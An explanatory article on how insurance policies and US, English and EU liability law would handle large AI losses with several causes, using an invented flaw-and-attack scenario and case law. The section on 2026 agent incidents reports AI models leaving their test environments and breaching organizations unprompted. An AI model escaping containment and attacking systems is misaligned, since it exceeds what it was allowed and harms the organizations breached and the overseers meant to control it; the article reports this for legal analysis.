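# Can insurance cover catastrophic AI losses that have many causes?

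## What does an insurance policy promise, and why do multiple causes matter?

An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. The policy limits that promise to particular kinds of loss, a set period, a maximum sum and, very often, particular causes. For example, a policy on a building might cover fire but exclude war. If an artillery shell sets the building on fire, fire and war are both causes of the damage, and whether the insurer must pay depends on which cause counts.

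Losses that involve artificial intelligence (AI) can have more causes than that. A single product may involve three companies. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a general-purpose AI model, a software firm builds a product on it, and a deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses the product. If a criminal then uses a flaw in the model to reach the hospital's records, an investigator could fairly blame the criminal or any of the three companies. The companies probably have different insurers and different policy wordings. In SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, Janeen Thomas, an attorney who represents policyholders, expects that lawsuits over AI will lead several insurers to argue about which of them must pay, and in what order.

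### The policyholder's own losses, and other people's

First-party insurance pays for what the policyholder itself loses: a burnt warehouse, corrupted data, the income that stops while a system is down. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder must legally pay to somebody else, and usually the cost of contesting the claim. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that model developers, software firms and deployers all need both. (Several of them work for insurers or brokers, and Trout's own employer sells AI policies.)

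The main difference is fault. A company claiming for damage to its own warehouse does not have to show that anyone was careless, but a liability insurer has to cover a victim's losses only if the policyholder is legally responsible for them. Defense costs are an exception, because they fall due before legal responsibility is decided. As SDV Law notes, the insurer's duty to defend a lawsuit is broader than its duty to pay the damages, so an allegation of negligent design alone may require it to pay for lawyers.

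### The main kinds of business policy

Most American businesses start with a commercial general liability (CGL) policy. Its Coverage A applies to claims of bodily injury or property damage caused by an "occurrence", which generally means an accident. Coverage B applies to personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. Insurers and policyholders can disagree about what counts as an accident. In March 2026 a plaintiff sued Google, alleging that conversations with its Gemini chatbot contributed to a user's suicide. The allegations are unproven. In such a case, SDV Law expects insurers to argue that the death was the user's intentional act, and policyholders to respond that the company itself neither expected nor intended it.

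Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers mistakes in the policyholder's services. Technology companies buy a version called Tech E&O, which mainly covers customers' financial losses and generally excludes bodily injury and property damage. It is meant to begin where the CGL policy ends, but some claims don't fit clearly under either policy, and each insurer can end up arguing that the other should pay.

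Cyber insurance combines first-party and liability cover for data breaches, ransomware and network outages. Property insurance covers physical damage and the income a business loses as a result. Property policies are either named-peril, which list the causes they cover, or all-risk (also called "open peril"), which cover every loss they do not expressly exclude (Supreme Court of California, 2005). A business can also buy contingent business interruption cover for when a supplier's failure stops its own work. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims that a company's leaders managed it badly or misled investors, and employment practices insurance covers claims such as discrimination in hiring.

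None of these categories is about AI, and AI losses cut across them. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, says that cover usually depends on the legal character of the claim, whatever technology is behind it. Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen job applicants. If the tool leaks their records, the claim falls under cyber insurance. If it rejects applicants because of their race, the claim falls under employment practices insurance. If the company sold the tool to others and it does not work, the customers' claims fall under Tech E&O, and a shareholder lawsuit over what the directors said about it falls under D&O. Each policy has its own exclusions, so a company can hold all four and still have part of its loss uncovered.

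In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four AI losses, each of which would engage different policies:

- a payment fraud that relies on a deepfake, meaning a fabricated voice or video of a real person
- a data breach involving AI
- a defective AI output that causes a third party loss
- an outage at a critical AI provider.

They did not say which policy would pay for which loss. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, thinks this omission is itself the finding. The likely candidates are crime or cyber insurance for the fraud, cyber for the breach, professional or general liability for the bad output, and contingent business interruption for the outage. But each guess depends on the wording of the particular policy.

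The same problem hides how much AI already costs insurers. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI ranks second among business risks in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking but is not in the top 20 in claims data. Allianz attributes this gap to many AI losses being recorded as cyber, D&O or product liability claims. That is plausible, but an insurer that cannot identify its AI claims cannot know how many it is missing.

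### Limits, retentions, layers and reinsurance

An insurer that accepts a claim rarely pays all of it. The policyholder first pays a fixed part of each loss, called the retention. A deductible is similar, but under a self-insured retention the policyholder usually also handles the claim and pays for its defense until the retention is used up. The insurer then pays the rest, up to the policy's limit. Often one limit applies to each claim and another, the aggregate limit, applies to all claims in the year combined.

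Large companies want more cover than one insurer will sell them, so they stack policies in layers to form a tower. Suppose a company has a $1 million retention, a first layer of $10 million and a second layer of $15 million, and suffers a $30 million loss. The company pays the first $1 million, the first insurer pays the next $10 million, and the second insurer pays the $15 million after that. The remaining $4 million exceeds the tower's limit, so the company pays that too, for a total of $5 million. This assumes that both insurers agree their policies cover the loss. Fenwick warns of competing AI exclusions within a single tower, in which case the first insurer might pay and the second refuse.

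Businesses may be unable to build large towers of layered coverage for AI risks. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, the insurers' research body, expects insurers to hesitate to offer high limits because the possible liabilities are so uncertain. It compares the situation to the early days of cyber insurance.

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which may take a share of a whole class of an insurer's policies or part of one large risk. This works best when losses arrive separately, as they do when the policies are on warehouses in different cities. Accumulation risk is the danger that one event produces claims on many policies at once. AI is prone to it because, as Trout and colleagues report, more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers. A reinsurer that takes business from twenty insurers to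 spread its risk could still face claims from all twenty because of one faulty model.

### Who must prove what

When an insurer and a policyholder disagree about coverage, American courts divide the burden of proof between them. The Supreme Court of California stated the usual rule in *Garvey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (1989), a case about a house extension that was pulling away from the main structure. The policyholder must show that the event falls within the policy's basic cover, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies.

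How much the owner must prove first depends on the policy. Under an all-risk property policy, the owner has to show physical loss, and the dispute then moves quickly to the exclusions. Under a named-peril policy, the owner has to prove that one of the listed causes contributed to the loss.

These burdens matter most when nobody can establish what happened, which is more likely with AI. Joani Green of S-RM, whom Hinton quotes, warns that "traditional logs may not be enough" to reconstruct an AI incident. An investigator may also need the instructions people gave the model, its replies, and the actions it took in other software. A deployer that kept none of these records may struggle to show that a covered event happened at all. Missing records can hurt the insurer just as much. Some insurers want to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model developer, but Trout and colleagues point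 out that insurers can't enforce such an exclusion without the right logs.

Courts also tend to interpret policies in the policyholder's favor. They read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, and when a clause has two reasonable meanings, they generally choose the one that favors cover. They do this because the insurer usually wrote the clause, on a standard form that the buyer could only accept or reject, and could have written it more clearly. Some courts apply the rule less readily when a large company negotiated its own wording. In Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, lawyers advising policyholders plan to use these principles against the broad AI exclusions that insurers introduced in 2026.

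Most policies still do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, such "silent" cover accounted for over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight). According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, read insurers' regulatory filings and concluded that silent policies may still cover AI losses but make disputes more likely. A policy can omit AI and still be unambiguous, though. For example, a property policy that covers physical damage would not pay a hospital for a week's lost income if no equipment was damaged.

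### Two questions about cause

Two different questions about cause run through any large AI loss, and it is easy to answer one while thinking about the other.

Liability law determines whether a party caused harm in a way that requires it to pay. According to Jia and colleagues, a claimant against an AI provider must typically prove that someone suffered actual harm and that the provider either negligently breached a duty of care to that person or broke a contract. The claimant must typically also prove that the breach was the "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to attach responsibility to it.

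In insurance law, the question is whether something the policy covers caused the loss. Judges use the phrase "proximate cause" here too, which adds confusion. In Garvey, the court adopted a commentator's view that "cause" in property insurance is "totally different" from cause in a liability policy. A property insurer and its customer agree on a list of perils, such as wind or explosion. When several of them combine, a court has to find the most important one, but it need not decide whether anyone was to blame.

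Under a liability policy both questions arise, one after the other. Justice Kaufman, who agreed with the result in *Garvey* but not with all the reasoning, gave an example of two people who are liable but not insured. One person files down the trigger of a pistol until it fires at a touch. Another drives over rough ground with the pistol pointing at a passenger, and it goes off. Both were careless, and both owe the passenger damages. But the driver has only a homeowner's policy, which excludes injuries from the use of vehicles, and the person who filed the trigger has only a motor policy. Neither insurer owes anything, because neither policy covers what its holder did.

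### An invented example: one flaw, 2,000 businesses

In a hypothetical case, a model developer releases an update with a security flaw, and a software firm's product delivers the update to 2,000 deployers. A group of attackers, possibly linked to a foreign state, finds the flaw and uses it against all of them. Each deployer loses $5 million, for a total of $10 billion. Some of the deployers' customers also suffer harm.

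The total is large but not absurd. Trout and colleagues judge that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurance markets without exceeding what they can bear. So the first difficulty is deciding who owes what to whom. These are the claims that might follow, with no view yet on whether any of them would succeed:

| Who might claim | On which policy | For what |
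|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Cyber, first-party part | Restoring systems and data; income lost in the meantime |
| Deployer | Contingent business interruption | Income lost because a supplier's product failed |
| Deployer | Property | Damaged equipment and the interruption that follows |
| Deployer | Crime | Money the attackers stole |
| Deployer | CGL, professional or cyber liability | Claims by its own customers |
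| Software firm | Tech E&O | Deployers' claims for financial loss |
| Software firm | CGL | Claims for bodily injury or property damage |
| Model developer | Tech E&O, CGL or product liability | Claims by the software firm, deployers or customers |
| Directors of any of these companies | D&O | Shareholders' claims about oversight or disclosure |
| Any of their insurers | Reinsurance | The reinsurer's share of what the insurer pays |

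The deployer's $5 million is its own loss, so its CGL policy doesn't cover it. The deployer needs first-party cover or someone to sue. Suing may be difficult, because many software providers limit or waive their liability in their terms of service, as Jia and colleagues note. If the deployer's insurer pays, it can usually take over the deployer's right to sue the software firm or the model developer. A first-party claim can then turn into a liability claim. The same loss goes to a second insurer under a different policy, and the other causal question has to be answered first.

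Each insurer will also describe the loss differently. The event was a cyberattack, which most cyber policies cover. It was also a failure of an AI model, which a newer policy may exclude, and if a state was behind it, an insurer may invoke a war exclusion. All three descriptions could be true at once. The parties could also dispute whether 2,000 losses from one flaw count as one loss or 2,000, which affects how the retentions and limits apply.

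The attackers meant to do the harm, but they are unlikely to pay for any of it. They do not usually buy liability insurance, and a court may never reach them.

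## Who is legally liable when developer, deployer and attacker all contributed?

With the attackers out of reach, the people they harmed will probably sue the companies whose products or carelessness let the attackers in. A company's liability insurer owes damages only if the company itself does. In the United States, whether the company owes damages depends mostly on tort law, the rules on when someone must compensate a person they have harmed, which vary by state. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that no American law shields software as such from tort claims.

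One claimant in the invented example is a patient who gets the wrong drug because the attack has shut down her hospital's medication records. Another is an online retailer that loses $5 million in sales while its systems are down but suffers no physical damage. The hospital and the retailer are both deployers.

### Carelessness, and whether it made a difference

The patient would normally have to show that at least one of the companies was negligent. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), explains that AI developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Industry custom matters a lot, so if most developers test for a certain kind of flaw before releasing an update, skipping the test is strong evidence of negligence. The software firm and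 the hospital have a duty of care too. Perhaps the firm should have checked the update before passing it on, and the hospital should have kept a paper backup.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to assign liability properly after an accident. A plaintiff can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, but that is slow and expensive.

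The patient must then prove causation. The basic test is met if the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and several parties can meet it for the same injury. The attackers could not have got in without the flaw, and the flaw would not have reached the hospital without the software firm. A nurse might have caught the mistake with a paper backup. So all three companies may be but-for causes of the injury, along with the attackers.

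She also has to show that the careless part of a company's conduct caused her injury. If the developer skipped a security test, she must show that the test would probably have found the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this will be hard to prove because AI models are opaque. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues for strict liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove negligence.

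Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court made the defendant pay in full, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor. This approach could help a patient with strong evidence that the developer skipped a standard test, but it won't help her much if her evidence of carelessness is also weak.

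Sometimes the victims can't identify the right defendant. Suppose the attackers used a second AI model to find the flaw. If they accessed that model through its developer's servers, there may be logs of their use. If they downloaded a copy and ran it themselves, the victims may never learn which model it was. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers an incentive to release models in the riskier, downloadable form, although a jury could treat that choice as negligent.

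In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California dealt with a similar problem by letting a plaintiff recover from several makers of the same drug in proportion to their market shares. That solution depended on the drugs being interchangeable, which AI models are not.

### When a crime comes in between

In tort law, the requirement of proximate cause limits a careless company's liability to harms of a reasonably foreseeable kind. The developer and deployer will probably argue that the attacker's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between their conduct and the injury.

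The RAND primer says most American courts today reject this argument if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. However, some courts in practice require the crime to be especially foreseeable, and some decline to impose liability even then. States already disagree in this way about guns. For AI, the evidence on foreseeability is mixed. Developers openly discuss how criminals might misuse their models, which suggests they foresee it, but many of the feared crimes have never happened before.

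A security flaw is hard for the companies to defend, because the main reason to look for one is that criminals might exploit it. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a crime does not prevent liability if the likelihood of that crime made the conduct negligent. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognized that an organization holding anthrax has a duty to guard against somebody stealing it and using it to kill. So the developer and the software firm probably can't escape the patient's claim just by blaming the attackers. They might do better to argue that attackers with a state's resources would have got past any reasonable precaution.

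Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a suit over a different kind of misuse, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no duty to warn anyone. Even if that argument succeeds, it would do little to help a developer that released a product with a security flaw, because whether the developer was careless does not depend on its knowing who the attackers are.

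The developer has a better defense if another organization changed the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and the model then misdiagnoses a patient. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that a court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to distrust the university. If the software firm in the earlier example had introduced the flaw while adapting the model, the developer could make the same argument.

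### The 2026 agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, a similar question arose without a human attacker. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had left their test environments, and nobody had told them to attack these organizations. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) concluded that no one can yet say who is liable.

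A claimant could sue the developer in negligence for its own conduct, and the court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care to contain its models. California has barred defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an article by Douglas in the insurance trade press, argues that both are becoming difficult to establish because models fail in unpredictable ways.

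A court can assess a company's precautions without understanding how its model works internally, just as it can judge whether a driver was careless without studying the driver's brain. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. Two of them have now disclosed breaches of this kind, so any developer would struggle to call the next one unforeseeable.

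### Is an AI model a product?

Someone injured by a defective product may not need to prove negligence. Under strict product liability, every company in the chain of sale can be liable for a defect. In the example, that could mean both the model developer and the software firm. The hospital only uses the product, so the patient would still have to prove that the hospital was negligent.

American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. She also let the mother pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying model. Google's position was roughly that of the model developer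 in the example. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

Other suits are continuing. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which also concerns a suicide, OpenAI is contesting both negligence and causation. It says that it tested the model thoroughly and that the user was already mentally ill. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. The allegations remain unproven. These cases may clarify the duty of care and whether AI is a product, but they concern harm to individual users. A court would still have to decide how the rules apply to an attack on 2,000 businesses.

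In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the Supreme Court of California refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for injuries from other companies' products, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against such unknowable risks. That ruling would not protect the model developer here, since the flaw was in the model itself. Product liability also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, so it would not normally apply to a model that is stolen from the developer or escapes during internal use.

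Many tort scholars would go further and make companies that sell AI pay for the injuries it causes, even without proof of negligence or a defect. The companies would have a reason to prevent accidents, and their liability insurance would compensate the victims. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that this ignores duplicated insurance. The patient's health insurer may already pay for her treatment, for example, so somebody would pay a second premium to cover the same injury.

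Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make AI safer, but argues that the people it is meant to protect would still be worse off if their insurance costs rose by more than the added safety was worth. His argument makes sense for routine injuries that victims have already insured. It is less persuasive for a catastrophe, where many victims would have too little insurance. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan may influence courts because they are reporters for the American Law Institute's project on AI (The ALI Adviser, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). Judges often follow the institute's work, though it does not bind them.

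### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A court can presume a defect or its effects if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

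The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party helped cause the damage, and its preamble gives the example of an attacker exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them.

However, only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. So the patient could rely on it if the attack happened in Europe, but the retailer could not.

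A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation in fault-based claims. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Fault-based claims still depend on each country's law.

### Losses that are only money

The retailer has a problem in America too, because courts there generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship. In the classic case, *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dock company carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the businesses that had chartered the ship could not use it during the delay. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover their losses from the dock company because the damaged property belonged to someone else. One reason for such limits is that a single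 mistake could otherwise create liability to an unlimited number of people.

The retailer lost sales because of a flaw in a model it had not bought directly from the developer, so it probably can't sue the developer for negligence. If the attack had physically destroyed its servers, the retailer could have claimed for them and for the resulting lost income. It is less clear whether corrupted data counts as physical damage. If most of the $10 billion in the example is lost income and the cost of restoring systems, tort law may leave most of it with the deployers and their first-party insurers, even if the developer was plainly careless.

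The organizations that the OpenAI and Anthropic models breached could face the same obstacle. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, forcing the company to spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. Existing tort law offers no remedy for that expense.

Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some precedent. In that case, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the fraudster's employer for poor supervision, even though the loss was purely financial. But that employer had reason to distrust a particular employee, and a court would need to extend the law to cover an AI model. If courts did so,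 liability insurers could face claims for a large class of losses that deployers now bear themselves.

### Dividing the bill

Suppose the patient wins $10 million. The jury assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the attackers, 20 percent to the model developer, 15 percent to the software firm and 5 percent to the hospital. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $10 million from any one of the companies. That company can then seek contributions from the others, but the companies that can pay will have to cover the attackers' $6 million. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so the developer owes $2 million and the patient does not recover the attackers' $6 million.

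States differ on whether a defendant can owe the whole sum or only its own share. Florida has abolished joint and several liability for most negligence claims. In Texas, a defendant usually has to be more than 50 percent responsible before it owes the whole sum, and it can ask the jury to assign a share to an unidentified criminal. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering. Lawmakers could also channel all liability to one party by statute, as they have for nuclear accidents.

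The developer's insurer could therefore owe five times as much for the same injury in one state as in another. The RAND primer predicts that a large-scale loss would lead to suits in many states at once, and that developers and their insurers would often pay costly settlements rather than risk a verdict. It also warns the damages could bankrupt a developer. Under joint and several liability, the software firm and the hospital might then have to pay the developer's share as well as their own.

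### Contracts move the loss afterwards

After a court divides the damages, contracts between the companies can reallocate them. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a certain kind of loss. If the software firm has agreed to indemnify the hospital for injuries caused by its software, the hospital can pay the patient and then recover the money from the firm, which may have a similar promise from the model developer. These contracts do not bind the patient, who did not sign them. A company that holds an indemnity can recover only as much as the company that gave it is able to pay.

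Under its contract with the software firm, the retailer can claim financial losses that it could not recover under tort law. But the contract may well cap what the firm owes, for instance at one year's fees. If the retailer pays $100,000 a year, the firm would owe at most 2 percent of the retailer's $5 million loss. If all 2,000 deployers had the same terms, the firm would owe at most $200 million of their $10 billion in losses. Some contracts also make the customer indemnify the seller for claims arising from how the customer used the product, which could shift part of the loss back to the deployer.

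Many states will not enforce a liability cap against claims of gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care, so customers with large losses have good reason to allege it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines canceled thousands of flights. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. The ruling shows that a software seller can't count on its cap to end a case early, though it did not decide whether Delta would win.

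An indemnity can also move a loss outside the insurance that would have covered it. The standard CGL policy excludes liability that the policyholder has only because of a contract. It makes an exception for some agreements to take on another party's tort liability for bodily injury or property damage. The software firm's promise about injured patients might qualify, but a promise to reimburse deployers for lost sales would not. Unless the firm's Tech E&O policy covers that second promise, the firm would have to pay the deployers itself.

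## Does a policy pay when covered and excluded causes combine?

A policy that covers a type of loss may still exclude one of its causes. Suppose the online retailer's policy pays for income lost when software fails but excludes cyberattacks. The retailer's systems went down because attackers used a security flaw in the product, so both the flaw and the attack caused the loss. The retailer will blame the flaw to get its claim paid, and the insurer will blame the attack to deny it.

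Insurers often add wording meant to settle such disputes in advance. Where the wording does not settle them, courts apply default rules, which differ from state to state and between America and England. The retailer would recover its full $5 million under some of these rules and nothing under others.

### The cause that matters most

Courts in most American states look for the "efficient proximate cause", or predominant cause, of the loss. Knutsen (2010), in *Confusion About Causation in Insurance*, cites a survey that puts about three-fifths of the states in this group. The insurer pays for the whole loss if the policy covers the predominant cause, even if an excluded cause contributed, and pays nothing if the policy excludes the predominant cause.

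The idea of a proximate cause developed in shipping cases, where English judges at first took "proximate" to mean nearest in time. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that reading in *Leyland Shipping* (1918). A German submarine had torpedoed a ship whose policy covered the perils of the sea but excluded hostilities. The crew got the ship to a harbor, where it lay exposed to wind and waves and sank three days later. Although the sea was the last cause, the Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate one, so the insurer owed nothing. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court explained that the test behind such decisions is whether the event made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of things. The torpedo made the sinking inevitable in this sense, and nothing abnormal happened afterwards to displace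 it as the cause.

California's version began with *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963). A builder had put a house on loose fill and installed the sewer line badly. The line broke, water soaked the ground, and the house sank. The owners' policy excluded subsidence but covered the negligent installation. The state's Supreme Court ruled for the owners, describing the efficient cause as "the one that sets others in motion".

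In *Garvey*, the 1989 case about the house extension, the owners' policy excluded earth movement but did not mention careless building, and both seemed to have contributed to the damage. The trial judge ruled that one covered cause was enough for the policy to pay, and the jury awarded the owners $47,000 plus $1 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of California sent the case back for a jury to decide which cause predominated. It preferred that test to the older phrase "moving cause" because it worried that people would take the phrase to mean whatever triggered the chain of events, however minor.

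This change could decide an AI claim. The flaw existed before the attack, so a court looking for the cause that started the chain of events would probably choose the flaw. A jury looking for the most important cause might well choose the attack. But juries do not always choose the more dramatic cause. In *State Farm Fire & Casualty Co. v. Von Der Lieth* (1991), a jury found that other people's negligence, which the policy covered, mattered more than the landslide it led to, and the Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict.

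### When one covered cause is enough

Justice Kaufman's pistol example came from *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Partridge* (1973), in which the same man filed the trigger and drove the car. Wayne Partridge was hunting jackrabbits from his car at night when a bump set off the pistol. The bullet paralyzed his passenger, Vanida Neilson, who sought $500,000. Partridge's motor policy had a $15,000 limit. His homeowner's policy had a $25,000 limit but excluded injuries arising from the use of a vehicle.

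In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance v. Partridge*, the Supreme Court of California held that the insurer owed money under both policies. Filing the trigger was negligent whoever was driving. If Partridge had lent the pistol to a friend who then drove over the bump, the homeowner's policy would clearly have covered Partridge's share of the blame. The court saw no reason why he should lose that cover because he was also the careless driver. Two judges dissented, arguing that the price of the homeowner's policy no doubt reflected the exclusion and that the majority had simply deleted it.

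In *Garvey*, the court accepted a version of this objection for property insurance. The owner of a damaged house can almost always find a covered cause, such as a builder's carelessness, so exclusions would mean very little if one covered cause were enough to require payment. The court therefore limited the *Partridge* rule to liability cases in which independent acts of negligence combine to cause an injury.

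The rule is still strong in liability insurance. Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule* reports that the court later applied it to pollution for which the State of California sought cover. The insurers wanted the case dismissed because the State could not show which part of the damage came from covered releases, but the court refused. The rule might also help a software firm if two intrusions damaged the same customer records and its policy covered only one of them.

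Florida uses a concurrent-cause rule for property insurance too. In *Sebo v. American Home Assurance* (2016), rain and wind had entered a badly built house that John Sebo had insured for more than $8 million. The policy covered rain and wind but excluded construction defects. The Florida Supreme Court found that the rain and the defects had "acted in concert" (quoted in Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog by lawyers for policyholders) and that nobody could reasonably single out one as the cause. It ruled that the policy did not bar a payout.

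Florida previously allowed such claims only when the causes were independent in origin, according to United Policyholders' *Sebo v. American Home Assurance Co* (2014). Carlton Fields, a law firm, reads the newer rule in *Sebo* as applying only when a court cannot determine an efficient proximate cause, so an insurer can still try to prove that the excluded cause predominated. The *National Law Review*'s *Florida Property Insurers Must Pay All Losses* predicts that courts will extend the decision to liability policies by analogy.

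### When the exclusion prevails

English courts also accept that a loss can have two effective causes, but they treat an excluded cause differently from one that the policy merely fails to cover. In *The Miss Jay Jay* (1987), a yacht sank because of rough seas and a bad design. The policy covered the rough seas and neither covered nor excluded the bad design. The Court of Appeal found the two causes roughly equal and made the insurer pay.

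The result was the opposite in *Wayne Tank & Pump Co. Ltd. v. Employers' Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd* (1973). Wayne Tank had installed a system at a modeling clay factory to pump a waxy ingredient through a plastic pipe wrapped in heating tape. A Wayne Tank employee switched on the heat and left the system unattended overnight before anyone had tested it. The pipe could not withstand the heat, and the factory burned down. Wayne Tank's liability policy covered the employee's carelessness but excluded damage caused by the nature of goods the company supplied.

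In *Wayne Tank*, the Court of Appeal held that the insurer owed nothing. Lord Justice Roskill said that if two causes operate together and the policy expressly excludes one, "the Policy does not pay". The reasoning is that an exclusion exists to remove losses the policy would otherwise cover, so it would be odd if a covered cause defeated it. A software firm could face the same argument if its policy covered its engineers' mistakes but excluded defects in the AI models it supplied.

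Not all courts have followed this approach. Knutsen describes *Derksen* (2001), a Canadian case in which a worker left a heavy sign base resting on an air compressor and then towed the compressor with his vehicle. The base flew into a school bus, killing one child and seriously injuring three. The employer's general liability policy excluded injuries from the use of vehicles. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this exclusion did not automatically bar coverage and that the policy still applied to the careless clean-up of the work site.

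### A badly installed water heater

In *Xia v. ProBuilders Specialty Insurance Company RRG* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court applied the efficient proximate cause rule to liability insurance, where it can force an insurer to pay despite a very broad exclusion. Zhaoyun Xia bought a new house in May 2006 and soon began to feel ill. In December, a technician found that the water heater's exhaust vent was not properly attached and was releasing carbon monoxide into the basement.

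Xia's builder had a commercial general liability (CGL) policy from ProBuilders, which excluded injuries from pollution, whatever had caused the pollution. ProBuilders refused even to defend the builder. Xia and the builder agreed on damages of $2 million. She promised not to collect the money from the builder, and in return the builder gave her its rights against ProBuilders.

The court agreed with ProBuilders that carbon monoxide was a pollutant and that the wording of the exclusion applied. But it ruled for Xia because the policy covered negligence, and a negligent installation had started the sequence of events that led to the pollution. The court also held that ProBuilders had acted in bad faith by refusing to defend the builder without considering this argument.

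Justice Madsen dissented. She wrote that Washington had previously applied the rule only to first-party policies, so ProBuilders could hardly have acted in bad faith by failing to predict the change. The builder had also looked for the cheapest policy that would satisfy its lender and the permit office, and had never asked for pollution coverage. Justice Gordon McCloud thought that the law was uncertain enough to oblige ProBuilders to pay for the builder's lawyers, but that ProBuilders did not owe the damages.

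Miller Nash's *In Extraordinary Ruling, Washington Supreme Court Applies “Efficient Proximate Cause” Rule* seems to overstate the decision's effect in warning that it might make most policy exclusions unenforceable. The court declined to reconsider the decision, as Law360 reported in *Wash. Justices Won't Rethink Pollution Exclusion Ruling* (2017), but the majority had said that ProBuilders could have excluded a specific kind of negligence, such as the bad installation of water heaters. It also distinguished earlier cases in which contractors had deliberately applied a toxic sealant and the fumes had made people ill. The exclusion still applied in those cases because the pollution came first. In *Hill and Stout v. Mutual of Enumclaw Insurance*, a later case about a business that had to close during the pandemic, the same court held that a virus exclusion applied despite the efficient proximate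 cause rule.

*Xia* could help the software firm in the example. If its policy covers negligence but excludes cyberattacks, the firm can compare the flaw to the badly attached vent and the attack to the gas. The comparison is imperfect because a cyberattack is deliberate, and an insurer would argue that a deliberate crime is itself the predominant cause. The insurer would probably still have to defend the firm during that dispute, because Washington requires insurers to defend any claim that their policies could conceivably cover.

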